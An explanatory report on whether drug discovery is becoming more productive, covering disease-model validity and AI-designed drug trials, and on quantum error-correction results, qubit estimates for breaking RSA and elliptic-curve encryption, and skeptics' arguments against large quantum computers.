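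The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists another 46 by 9 October, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 60. Half of them came after June, which may have more to do with the agency than with science. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) describes layoffs and repeated changes of leadership there, and quotes a consultant who calls approvals a lagging indicator. The count also gives every approval equal weight, though the 2026 list includes three agents that make medical scans clearer and an eye treatment based on bevacizumab, which doctors have used against cancer since 2004.

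The cost of developing a drug has risen too. The accounting firm Deloitte tracks the 20 largest drug companies and divides their research spending, including the cost of failures, among the drugs they bring through development. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* puts the average cost per drug at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024. Seventeen of the companies spent more, while the number of drugs in late-stage development fell by 4.6%. A one-year rise is weak evidence of a trend, since the average fell from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $2.0 billion in 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pharma R&D return on investment at highest level in 8 years*.

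Profits are a poor guide to research productivity. Deloitte expects a 7.0% return on drugs now in late development, the third yearly rise in a row. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the expected return would be 2.9%, down from 3.8% a year earlier.

Cheaper biology probably helped end the decline. Scannell and Bosley attribute the rise in approvals from about 2012 to drugs for rare diseases and particular types of cancer with strong, simple genetic causes. Genetic tests can show which patients have the fault a drug was designed to correct. By the FDA's count, half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases. Common diseases tend to have many weak genetic causes, so knowing a patient's genome helps much less.

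### Why testing more compounds may not help

Drug companies cannot try thousands of compounds on people, so they test them in models such as a purified protein, a dish of cells or a mouse. About 90% of the candidates that do well enough in these models to enter human trials later fail. Scannell and Bosley asked whether a company should spend its money on testing more compounds or on better models.

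They gave each candidate two scores, one for how well it does in the model and one for how well it would do in people. The correlation between the scores, which they call predictive validity, is 1 if the model ranks candidates perfectly and 0 if it ranks them no better than chance. The company develops only the candidates with the highest model scores. Testing more candidates lets it be more selective, but if the correlation is low, the compounds that work best in mice often won't be the ones that would work best in people.

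The following table applies the simplest version of their calculation to a case where 1% of all candidates would work in people.

| Correlation between model and people | Compounds tested for each one chosen | Chosen compounds that would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 100,000 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 35% |

Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 achieves almost as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds, though many people in the industry would celebrate the extra screening and consider a 0.1 difference in correlation too small to notice.

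Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't make up for a weak model either. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two successive tests, each with a correlation of 0.7, need 33, and three, each with a correlation of 0.6, need 70. The single test also passes a smaller share of bad candidates.

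Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average model has got worse over time. A good model leads to a good treatment, after which companies have little reason to work on that disease. They move on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where the models are poor, and keep using those models because they have no others. This would explain how drug research could become less productive while every tool it used improved.

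The evidence for this history is mostly indirect. Nobody can measure the correlations precisely, because that would require giving many untested compounds to people. The calculation shows that a modest decline in the quality of models could have cancelled enormous gains in speed, but it can't show that this happened.

Some older methods fit the theory. In the early 1970s, chemists developing drugs to reduce stomach acid tested them in live animals. One experiment let them observe acid production, side effects and how long the drug lasted. Each round of testing was slow and covered few compounds, but Scannell told Lubroth that each one was remarkably informative. Later, companies began by searching huge collections of molecules for the one that bound most tightly to a chosen protein, and often discovered too late that it had other serious faults.

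Companies also have a weak incentive to build better models. Once a company publishes early trial results, competitors can see which protein its drug targets and develop their own drugs without having paid for the model. Academics seldom build careers by checking whether a particular mouse model responds to drugs as people do.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI could improve the models as well as increase the number of compounds. The results so far suggest that it has been better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should do. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted how many drug candidates from AI-focused biotechnology companies had completed each trial phase by the end of 2023. BIO, an American industry group, published average success rates for the whole industry in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing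 Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

| Phase | What it mainly tests | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| II | Whether the drug appears to work | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

The comparison is rough, because BIO counts a drug as successful only if it moves on to the next phase, and companies sometimes drop drugs for commercial reasons. The Phase I result is still impressive. With only ten drugs in Phase II, the true success rate there could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Success in Phase I depends largely on the chemistry of the molecule, which computers can predict fairly well, whereas success in Phase II depends on whether the researchers understood the disease.

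Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a lung-scarring disease, went through a Phase II trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Results from groups this small can easily be misleading. In late 2025 Takeda reported Phase III success for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed largely by computer simulation, but the drug was not on the FDA's list of approvals as of 9 October 2026.

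These examples haven't yet changed the industry's overall costs. Deloitte found that AI had not produced the large-scale savings companies expected, and blamed their habit of running separate pilot projects in each department. Scannell raised a more basic concern with Lubroth, that companies training AI on data from poor disease models will only produce wrong answers faster.

### The time that human trials take

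BIO put the average time from the start of Phase I to approval at 10.5 years, of which the FDA's review took only 1.3. A better way of finding molecules shortens the work before Phase I.

Part of the delay is administrative. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients, recruits 20 a month and follows each for two years. Recruitment takes 30 months and the whole trial takes 54. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could search health records for suitable patients. If that doubled the pace of recruitment, the trial would take 39 months. Even if all 600 patients joined on the first day, the trial would take 24 months because of the two-year follow-up.

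Researchers can shorten the follow-up by measuring something that changes sooner. In July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide for lowering LDL cholesterol, an effect that takes far less time to demonstrate than preventing heart attacks. For many diseases nobody has found a measurement as reliable as cholesterol. A quick measurement that predicts patients' health badly can mislead researchers just as a bad mouse model can, but it may also lead to the sale of a drug that doesn't help patients.

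### More ideas than anyone can test

Scientists outside the drug industry report a similar bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question scientific agents raise for policymakers and funders.

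A growing backlog doesn't mean that research is slowing. If a laboratory has twice as many ideas as before and tests 50% more, its backlog grows even though it is learning faster. The survey also relied on scientists' impressions and covered many fields besides medicine.

Testing an idea in biology often requires new DNA. To test a protein designed on a computer, a laboratory orders a gene for it and puts the gene into cells, which then make the protein. In the mid-2020s, Twist Bioscience, a large Californian DNA manufacturer, advertised gene fragments from about 7 cents a base. At the lowest advertised price for sequencing, reading one position of a human genome 30 times costs about two millionths of a cent, so making a base costs about 3.5 million times as much as reading one. At 7 cents a base, the DNA for a whole human genome would cost $210 million.

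Writing DNA is harder than reading it because the usual chemistry adds one base at a time and errors accumulate. If each addition succeeds 99.5% of the time, only 37% of strands reach 200 bases intact, so manufacturers have to make short pieces, join them and check the result. Making many short strands in one batch is much cheaper per base, but the laboratory may have to assemble them itself.

A protein with 400 building blocks needs a gene of 1,200 bases, or $84 at Twist's price. Ten thousand designs would cost $840,000, which is a serious obstacle for a university laboratory but about 0.03% of what Deloitte says a large company spends per drug. Cheaper gene synthesis would let more people test more proteins, but it would have little direct effect on the cost of a medicine unless the tests also became better at predicting what happens in patients.

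### Signs that testing is getting easier

A higher success rate in Phase II would be the most useful early sign, because poor disease models do the most damage there. If AI-discovered drugs really succeed 40% of the time, about 140 of them would have to complete Phase II before researchers could reliably distinguish that rate from the industry's 29%. A shorter average time from the first human trial to approval would show that trials were speeding up, provided that regulators had not started to accept weaker evidence.

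Approvals per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of R&D spending are the final test, but they respond slowly. If Eroom's law reversed and this ratio doubled every nine years, it would rise by 8% a year. The number of approvals fell by 26% in 2022 and rose by 49% in 2023, so detecting such a trend would take many years of data.

Companies could check sooner whether their disease models are improving by testing them on drugs with known effects in people. Scannell and Bosley recommend standard collections of drugs for this purpose, but the collections would have to be large. With 100 drugs, chance typically shifts the measured correlation by about 0.09, nearly as much as the improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 that can help as much as a hundredfold increase in screening.

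## Are quantum computers improving fast enough?

Quantum engineers can check their progress much sooner than drug developers can, because they can run the same test thousands of times and count the failures. By that measure, they have progressed quickly since 2024, making logical qubits far more reliable. Over the same period, theorists have found ways to do the same calculations with fewer logical qubits. But the machines that produced the best results have about 100 physical qubits, and breaking encryption, the best-studied useful calculation, needs at least ten thousand.

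### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only when at least two flip, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the failure rate drops to about 0.001%.

Engineers can't correct errors in qubits simply by copying and checking them, as they can with ordinary bits, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition of 0 and 1. Qubits are also subject to both bit flips, which swap 0 and 1 as in an ordinary computer, and phase flips, which change the relation between the 0 and 1 parts of a superposition.

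Engineers therefore spread the state of one logical qubit over many data qubits and add check qubits. A cycle of error correction works as follows:

1. Each check qubit interacts with a small group of data qubits.
2. The machine measures the check qubits. Each result reveals whether an odd number of qubits in the group have flipped, but not what the data qubits hold, so the stored state survives.
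3. A program called a decoder compares the results with those of other cycles and works out which errors most probably caused them.
4. The machine corrects the errors, usually by keeping a record of them in software and adjusting the final answer.

A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, a code of distance 5 any two, and a code of distance 7 any three. If more errors than that occur close together, the decoder may misidentify them, and the logical qubit then fails undetected.

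### The threshold

A larger code corrects more errors, but it also contains more qubits that can fail. Which effect wins depends on how reliable the physical qubits are. Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, give the usual approximation:

P = C · (p/t)^((d+1)/2)

- P is the logical error rate.
- p is the physical error rate.
- t is the threshold, which depends on the code.
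- d is the code distance.
- C is a constant, roughly 0.1 or less.

A larger code makes the logical qubit better if p is below the threshold and worse if p is above it, because p/t is then greater than 1. Raising the distance by two adds 1 to the exponent, which divides the logical error rate by t/p, the suppression factor Λ.

The most widely studied design, the surface code, has a threshold of about 1%. A physical error rate of 0.1% would therefore give a Λ of about 10, and 0.5% would give about 2. At 0.9%, just below the threshold, Λ is only 1.1, so engineers would have to raise the distance by 14 to halve the logical error rate.

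Well below the threshold, better physical qubits bring increasing returns. Halving the physical error rate doubles Λ, which cuts the logical error rate 16-fold at distance 7 and about 8,000-fold at distance 25.

### Google and Harvard get below the threshold

Google demonstrated this in 2024 with Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. According to Communications of the ACM, the team stored one logical qubit in grids of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 data qubits (distances 3, 5 and 7). The error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1 at each step, reaching 0.14% per cycle at distance 7. *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) reanalyzes Google's data and reports a factor of 2.04 for both steps.

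Willow completes a cycle in about a microsecond, as the physicist John Preskill notes in *Beyond NISQ* (2025). At an error rate of 0.14% per cycle, the chance that the logical qubit has failed reaches one half after about 500 cycles, or half a millisecond. Willow showed that larger error-correcting codes reduce errors, but its logical qubit failed too quickly for long calculations.

A year later, Google had reduced the error rate at distance 7 to 0.077%. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025) describes Google's AI system, which adjusts more than a thousand control settings in response to the errors that the check qubits detect. After experts had tuned the chip by hand, the system removed about 20% of the remaining logical errors. The rest of the improvement came from other advances.

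*Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (Bluvstein, Geim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a very different machine at Harvard, which holds up to 448 rubidium atoms in laser beams and moves them during a calculation. At distance 5, a stored logical qubit failed in 0.62% of cycles, 2.14 times less often than at distance 3. The physicists discarded no runs for this result, although they did for some others. Atoms sometimes escape the beams. By recording which atoms were missing and using a machine-learning decoder, the team made the result 1.73 times better than it was with conventional methods.

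The evidence for Λ is weaker here than for Willow, because the Harvard group compared only two distances over four cycles. They expect the threshold to be about 1.15 times lower over many cycles, which would reduce Λ to about 1.9. Their larger achievement was to combine all the main parts of an error-corrected computer in one machine. Still, Bluvstein said in the Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* that many technical challenges remain before anyone can build a computer with millions of qubits.

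### IBM's 70 logical qubits

In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had run a program with 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits. They reported an effective error rate one tenth of the physical rate. The team discarded nearly all of its runs, which IBM didn't mention in its announcement, so the result may not be as far ahead of storing a single logical qubit as it looks.

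*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the experiment, with 64 logical qubits on 76 physical ones. The other 12 were check qubits, enough to detect errors but too few to identify what to correct. The team therefore kept only the runs in which no check detected an error, about one in 2,600, which left 1,389 results from a quarter of an hour of computing.

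If a program twice as large had errors at the same rate, about one run in seven million would pass the error checks. At this experiment's speed, the team would wait almost half an hour for each result. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that error detection alone cannot scale indefinitely. IBM's 70 logical qubits are therefore not comparable with Google's one, whose errors the decoder corrected without discarding runs.

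IBM also said that the calculation was beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. Within weeks, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) had simulated the original 70-qubit program, which took about 159 hours of work for a single AI chip. IBM's team then changed the layout from a line of qubits to a ring and made the people who had simulated the first version co-authors. The new program appears too hard for their method.

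### Quantinuum's Helios

The largest drop in error rates came in autumn 2026 from Helios, a machine made by Quantinuum. Helios has 98 qubits, each a single barium ion. It moves the ions so that any two can interact, whereas the qubits on a chip like Willow interact only with their neighbours.

*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, September 2026) reported a code called Helix, which stores two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. Each logical qubit failed in 0.0046% of cycles, with no runs discarded.

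In October, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reported a lower error rate from a different design, the colour code. Each run stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles.

| Code distance | Physical qubits, including checks | Failed runs | Error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 0.055% |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 0.0038% |
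| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 0.0005% |

The last figure is five errors per million cycles. Across the three distances, Λ was about 12, with a likely range of 10 to 15.

The result at distance 7 is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. The error rate fell about 14-fold from distance 3 to distance 5 but only about 8-fold from distance 5 to distance 7. With so few failures, chance could explain the difference.

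Much of the improvement came from dealing with ions that slip out of the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1. Such an ion disturbs every operation that involves it. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to push these ions back, which reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5 compared with an earlier remedy alone.

They also decoded the results after the experiment, using a program that is generally too slow to keep up with a running quantum computer. Two neural networks that are fast enough gave a Λ of 7 or 8. Another decoder gave 11, and tests on a laptop suggest it could keep up too.

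Helios is much slower than Willow. The neural networks take 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle, which Lavasani and colleagues describe as about ten times faster than Helios produces the data. A cycle on Helios must therefore take several milliseconds, and Willow can complete thousands of cycles in that time.

The lowest published error rate at distance 7 fell 280-fold between Google's 2024 result and Quantinuum's in October 2026, a halving time of less than three months. That rate is a poor basis for extrapolation because most of the fall reflects the difference between Google's superconducting circuits and Quantinuum's ions. On Willow alone, the error rate took about 13 months to halve. Without figures for research spending, nobody can tell whether research productivity rose or fell.

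### Storing is easier than computing

The error rates given so far for Willow, Harvard's atoms and Helios are for logical qubits that only hold a state. A computer also has to make logical qubits interact, which creates new errors and spreads old ones.

| Code on Helios | Error rate per cycle, stored | Error rate per two-qubit logical operation |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.0046% | 0.028% |
| Colour code, distance 5 | 0.0038% | 0.007% |
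| Colour code, distance 7 | 0.0005% | not measured |

The best two-qubit operation failed in seven out of 100,000 uses, more than ten times as often as the best stored qubit. This comparison exaggerates how much harder it is to operate on qubits than to store them, because the operation used distance 5 and the stored qubit used distance 7. At distance 5 the gap is about twofold, and for Helix it is sixfold. Quantinuum couldn't test the operation at distance 7, because two logical qubits at that distance would need 146 physical qubits.

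Both kinds of operation failed less often with error correction. Operations on unprotected pairs of ions failed roughly 0.1% of the time, so error correction at distance 5 cut the failure rate by a factor of 14.

The tests also covered only Clifford operations, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. To do something they can't, a quantum computer also needs an operation such as the T gate. Engineers usually supply T gates by preparing fragile "magic states" in advance and using one up for each gate. Lavasani and colleagues list reliable magic states and decoding while the machine runs among the remaining steps.

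Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved, told New Scientist that it remains to be seen whether error rates stay this low during more complex operations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Quantinuum (2026) also warns investors, in the legal notice attached to its announcement, that the results might not carry over to larger machines or to computation.

### How many physical qubits does a good logical qubit need?

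Suppose a company wants a stored logical qubit with an error rate of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) per cycle. Helios has an error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7, so the company has to reduce it by a factor of five million. With a Λ of 12, increasing the distance to 19 reduces the error rate by a factor of about three million, which comes close to the target, and increasing it to 21 reduces the error rate by a factor of about 36 million, which meets it.

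A colour code of distance d uses (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits per logical qubit, which is 271 at distance 19 and 331 at distance 21, or roughly 300. Quantinuum itself estimates that 100 logical qubits would need 30,000 physical qubits, compared with 900,000 on a superconducting machine, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

The figure of 300 leaves out the check qubits. With those included, the experiment used (3d² − 1)/2 qubits per logical qubit at distance d, which is 541 at distance 19 and 661 at distance 21. A company might need fewer if it reused check qubits across successive groups of ions, but each cycle would then take longer.

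Willow's logical error rate is 0.14% at distance 7 and has to fall by a factor of 1.4 billion. It falls by a factor (Λ) of about 2.1 each time the distance increases by 2, so reaching the target takes about 28 steps, to a distance of about 63. Each logical qubit then needs roughly 8,000 physical qubits, because a surface code of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits. When both counts include check qubits, Helios's advantage is about 13-fold, compared with 30-fold in Quantinuum's estimate.

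The table repeats the calculation for other targets, with check qubits included.

| Target error rate per cycle | Helios: distance | Helios: physical qubits | Willow: distance | Willow: physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 | 433 | about 51 | about 5,200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 19 to 21 | 541 to 661 | about 63 | about 7,900 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 25 | 937 | about 81 | about 13,000 |

Troyer, Nayak and Martinis expect useful work to begin at an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁰. Breaking encryption requires a lower rate. A calculation that uses 1,400 logical qubits for eight hours, with a cycle every microsecond, has about 40 trillion chances for an error. At a rate of 10⁻¹² per qubit per cycle, about 40 errors would occur, so the rate needs to be closer to 10⁻¹⁵.

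**All these counts assume that Λ stays constant as the code grows**, and nobody has tested that at distances close to these. The Willow figure is an extrapolation of 28 steps from three measurements, and the Helios figure is an extrapolation of six or seven steps, also from three. The logical error rate could stop falling because of rare events that disturb many qubits at once, such as the radiation bursts that limited a later Willow experiment in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026).

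The Willow estimate is also more sensitive than the Helios estimate to a small change in Λ. If Willow's Λ fell from 2.1 to 1.8, the number of physical qubits needed for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² would rise from 8,000 to about 12,500. If Helios's Λ were 8, as in its last step, its count would rise only to about 800.

Better physical qubits would help Willow's design greatly at first. Halving their error rate would double Λ and cut the number of physical qubits needed for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² from 8,000 to about 2,200. A second halving would cut it to about 1,100, and a third to about 600. Each halving would reduce the logical error rate at a fixed distance by the same large factor, but would save fewer qubits than the one before.

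### The falling cost of breaking encryption

The number of qubits a machine needs also depends on the calculation. The best-studied example is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a number with 2,048 binary digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that could find them efficiently. Researchers have since worked out in growing detail what machine would be needed to run it, so RSA-2048 has become a standard benchmark.

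*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) lists the two best-known estimates of how many physical qubits are required. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced the estimate to 897,864 in 2025.

Three estimates from 2026 are lower still. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits are needed. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 22,600 cat qubits, a special type of qubit. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 13,000 atomic qubits, or 102,000 for a faster version.

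The last column of the table multiplies the number of qubits by the running time.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 |
| Gidney, 2025 | 897,864 | under a week | up to 6.3 |
| Webster and colleagues | under 100,000 | about a month | up to about 3 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |
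| Cain and colleagues, larger machine | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 |
| Cain and colleagues, smaller machine | about 13,000 | roughly three years or more | 13 or more |

Cain and colleagues give only a rough estimate for the smaller machine, which they say would take about 100 times as long as their attacks on elliptic-curve encryption, the fastest of which takes 10 days.

Between 2019 and early 2026, the number of qubits required fell 200-fold, halving more than once a year on average. The number of qubit-days fell by only perhaps half, because the newer methods mostly save qubits by running for longer. That is still useful, since running a machine for a month is easier than building one 200 times as large.

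### Better algorithms or bolder hardware?

The estimate fell from 20 million to 900,000 qubits without assuming better hardware. Both figures assume a physical error rate of 0.1%, a one-microsecond cycle and qubits that interact only with their neighbours. A better algorithm reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,190 to 1,399, a factor of 4.4. Gidney built on work by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, who had found a way to use far fewer logical qubits in exchange for many more operations.

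The remaining factor of five came from error correction, as the total number of physical qubits per logical qubit fell from about 3,200 to 640. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues attribute the drop to a denser way of storing idle logical qubits and a way of making magic states with fewer physical qubits.

Webster and colleagues keep the same error rate and cycle time but replace the surface code, which uses a separate patch of qubits for each logical qubit, with codes that store many logical qubits in one shared block. This is mainly an improvement in error correction, but it adds one hardware requirement. The machine needs longer-range links because the checks in a shared block have to connect qubits that aren't neighbours.

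Their design also depends on fast cycles. If a cycle takes a millisecond instead of a microsecond, finishing in a month requires 9.5 million qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, or 2.7 million at 0.01%. Helios's cycles are even slower, so a version with more ions but the same speed would lose much of the advantage of its low error rates.

The 22,593-qubit estimate depends on more ambitious hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues mostly work at Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores information in microwave oscillations of opposite phase. Stronger oscillations make bit flips exponentially rarer but phase flips only proportionally more common. The error-correcting code can then be designed mainly for phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

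Pappalardo and colleagues assume for their headline figure that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If a flip occurred about once an hour, the machine would need an extra layer of error correction and about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the rate of phase flips matters much less, raising the total to 25,673 qubits and the running time to 3.63 days.

Cain and colleagues, several of whom work at the quantum computing company Oratomic, combine Gidney's algorithm with very dense codes. One stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data atoms. It needs connections between distant atoms, which machines that can move their atoms are well suited to provide. They assume each cycle takes one millisecond, several times faster than in the comparable experiment. Physicists have held 6,100 atoms in a single array but have computed with only about 500 at once.

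Even the more conservative estimates assume better physical qubits than Willow's. With a threshold of about 1%, Willow's Λ of 2.1 implies an effective physical error rate of about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% that Gidney assumed. Willow's successors would have to reach 0.1% and maintain it across hundreds of thousands of qubits.

### Elliptic curves may fall first

Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and many websites, is an easier target for a quantum computer than RSA because it uses shorter keys for the same security against ordinary computers. Żarski and colleagues report that in March 2026, Ryan Babbush and his co-authors estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. Babbush's team withheld the method but published a mathematical proof that it exists.

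The secrecy didn't hold others back for long. In June, another group published a method that needs similar resources, and people competed in an open contest to improve the most resource-intensive step. By late July, the best entry had cut the contest's measure of resource use by more than half, although the two versions count resources somewhat differently. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted.

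Other types of machine would again need fewer qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate about 29,600 cat qubits and one hour, compared with 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours in a 2023 estimate cited by Dallaire-Demers and colleagues. The neutral-atom designs of Cain and colleagues use about 10,000 to 26,000 atoms, and the fastest takes 10 days.

### How far apart are machines and requirements?

Helios has 98 qubits, and the Pinnacle design needs up to 100,000, about a thousand times as many. If the number of good qubits in a machine doubled every year and the requirement stayed the same, the gap would close in ten years. If the requirement also halved every year, it would close in five. The requirement has fallen that fast since 2019, but theorists may not keep finding savings, and each saving that lengthens the calculation requires a lower error rate.

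The companies' own schedules fall in a similar range. Quantinuum plans to make an error-corrected computer called Apollo available by 2029. Communications of the ACM reports that IBM is aiming for about 10,000 physical qubits by 2029 and about 100,000 around 2033. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, using assumptions that range from cautious to aggressive, expect a machine that can break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption between 2027 and 2033.

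The early end of that range would require a very sudden change. In late 2026, the largest logical qubit on Helios used 73 of its 98 physical qubits, and breaking elliptic-curve cryptography requires more than a thousand logical qubits working together.

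## What could stop quantum computers from growing or paying off

Every schedule for a large quantum computer depends on errors staying small and mostly independent as the machine grows. A few scientists think this is physically impossible. Others think it is possible but doubt that anyone can build such a machine at a reasonable price or find enough uses for it.

### Kalai's conjecture about noise

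The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for two decades that quantum computers will never outdo ordinary ones. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) returns to a conjecture he first published in 2006 about entangled qubits, whose joint state can't be described one qubit at a time. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has a small chance of scrambling both at once, and that this chance is about as high as for two qubits that have just interacted directly.

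An example with three qubits shows how Kalai's view differs from the standard theory. An engineer can entangle qubits 1 and 3 without bringing them together, by linking 1 to 2, linking 2 to 3 and then measuring 2. Suppose each link has a 0.5% chance of scrambling the two qubits it joins. In the standard theory, noise fully scrambles both 1 and 3 only if both links fail, which happens once in 40,000 attempts. Kalai expects it to happen close to once in 200 attempts.

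Such noise would ruin error correction, because an error-correcting code entangles many qubits. Kalai proves this for a simplified model in which noise hits at least one qubit of any given pair with probability t, and both in a third of those cases. If t is 0.5%, at least a quarter of the qubits fail together about once every 900 cycles, however large the machine is. If errors were independent, the chance of such an event would shrink exponentially as the machine grew.

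Quantinuum's colour-code experiment provides a rough test of Kalai's conjecture. Two-qubit operations on its unprotected ions failed about 0.1% of the time, and the distance-7 code ran for 580,000 cycles in total. With t at 0.1%, Kalai's model implies about 130 events in which at least a quarter of the qubits failed together. If half of these events had spoiled the stored state, the experimenters would have counted about 65 failures, but they counted three. Kalai doesn't specify the exact rate, so a weaker version of the conjecture could still be true, but a rate twenty times lower would hardly be comparable to the error rate of ordinary operations.

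Kalai considers the conjecture open and proposes testing it directly on three or four qubits. Experimenters would send 16 different input states through the indirect link, measure the outputs, and reconstruct the noise. He concedes that most experimenters think the idea is too unlikely to be worth their time.

His second argument, in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), assumes only ordinary noise. He reasoned that noise low enough for good error correction would already let machines without error correction outperform ordinary computers. His work with Guy Kindler suggested that such machines could not do so, because noise destroys the patterns in the output that are hard to compute. He therefore predicted that near-term attempts to outperform ordinary computers or achieve good error correction would fail.

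The Willow and Helios results are strong evidence against the prediction about error correction. The other prediction is harder to judge. Kalai and several statisticians found that the data from Google's 2019 experiment differed substantially from Google's noise model, and other researchers have found fast classical methods for some noisy quantum programs.

### Dyakonov's continuous parameters

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argues that engineers would have to control too many quantities. Describing 1,000 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, continuous numbers, far more than there are particles in the universe. In *When will we have a quantum computer?*, Dyakonov (2019) compares controlling them to riding a bicycle with a thousand joints, and answers the title's question with "never". He also asks how precise the operations must be. Many involve the square root of 2, for which 1.41 might be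 close enough, or engineers might need 1.41421356237.

Engineers control each qubit and each interaction between qubits, rather than adjusting the 10³⁰⁰ numbers separately, and the number of controls grows roughly in proportion to the size of the machine. A reply from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, compares this to ordinary chips, which restore their signals at every stage so that noise doesn't build up across billions of parts.

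Error correction does something similar for qubits. If a qubit has rotated slightly too far, measuring the check qubits turns the small error into either no error or a complete flip. Rounding the square root of 2 to 1.41 would cause a flip about once in 110,000 operations, far below the surface code's threshold. The machine still has to check often, because identical small rotations add up, and a hundred such operations without a check could raise the chance of a flip to 9%.

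In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that slow drift in the equipment, if small enough, is just another source of noise for the error-correcting code to correct. In the comments on the post, John Preskill agrees with Dyakonov that theorists should do more to relate their assumptions to realistic noise, but finds no concrete objection to error correction in Dyakonov's paper.

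Dyakonov's practical forecast was wrong. He wrote in 2019 that going from 5 qubits to 50 seemed to present "hardly surmountable experimental difficulties", but Helios has 98 qubits.

### Palmer's limit on useful qubits

Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, thinks quantum theory may stop working for large entangled systems. In the standard theory, the angles that describe a qubit's state can take any value. In *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, Palmer (2025) proposes that nature allows only certain fractions, so each qubit carries a finite number of bits, L.

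A group of N qubits then carries N × L bits, while the standard theory needs 2^(N+1) − 2 separate numbers to describe it. If L were 16, five qubits would have 80 bits for 62 numbers, but six would have only 96 bits for 126 numbers. Beyond that point, a calculation that uses all the numbers would lose its advantage over an ordinary computer. For large L, the limit on the number of qubits is roughly the base-2 logarithm of L.

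Palmer assumes that gravity sets L, and estimates limits of about 200 qubits for electrons in quantum dots, 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions. He estimates that no technology could exceed about 1,000 qubits, and predicts that nobody will factor a 2,048-bit RSA number with a quantum computer.

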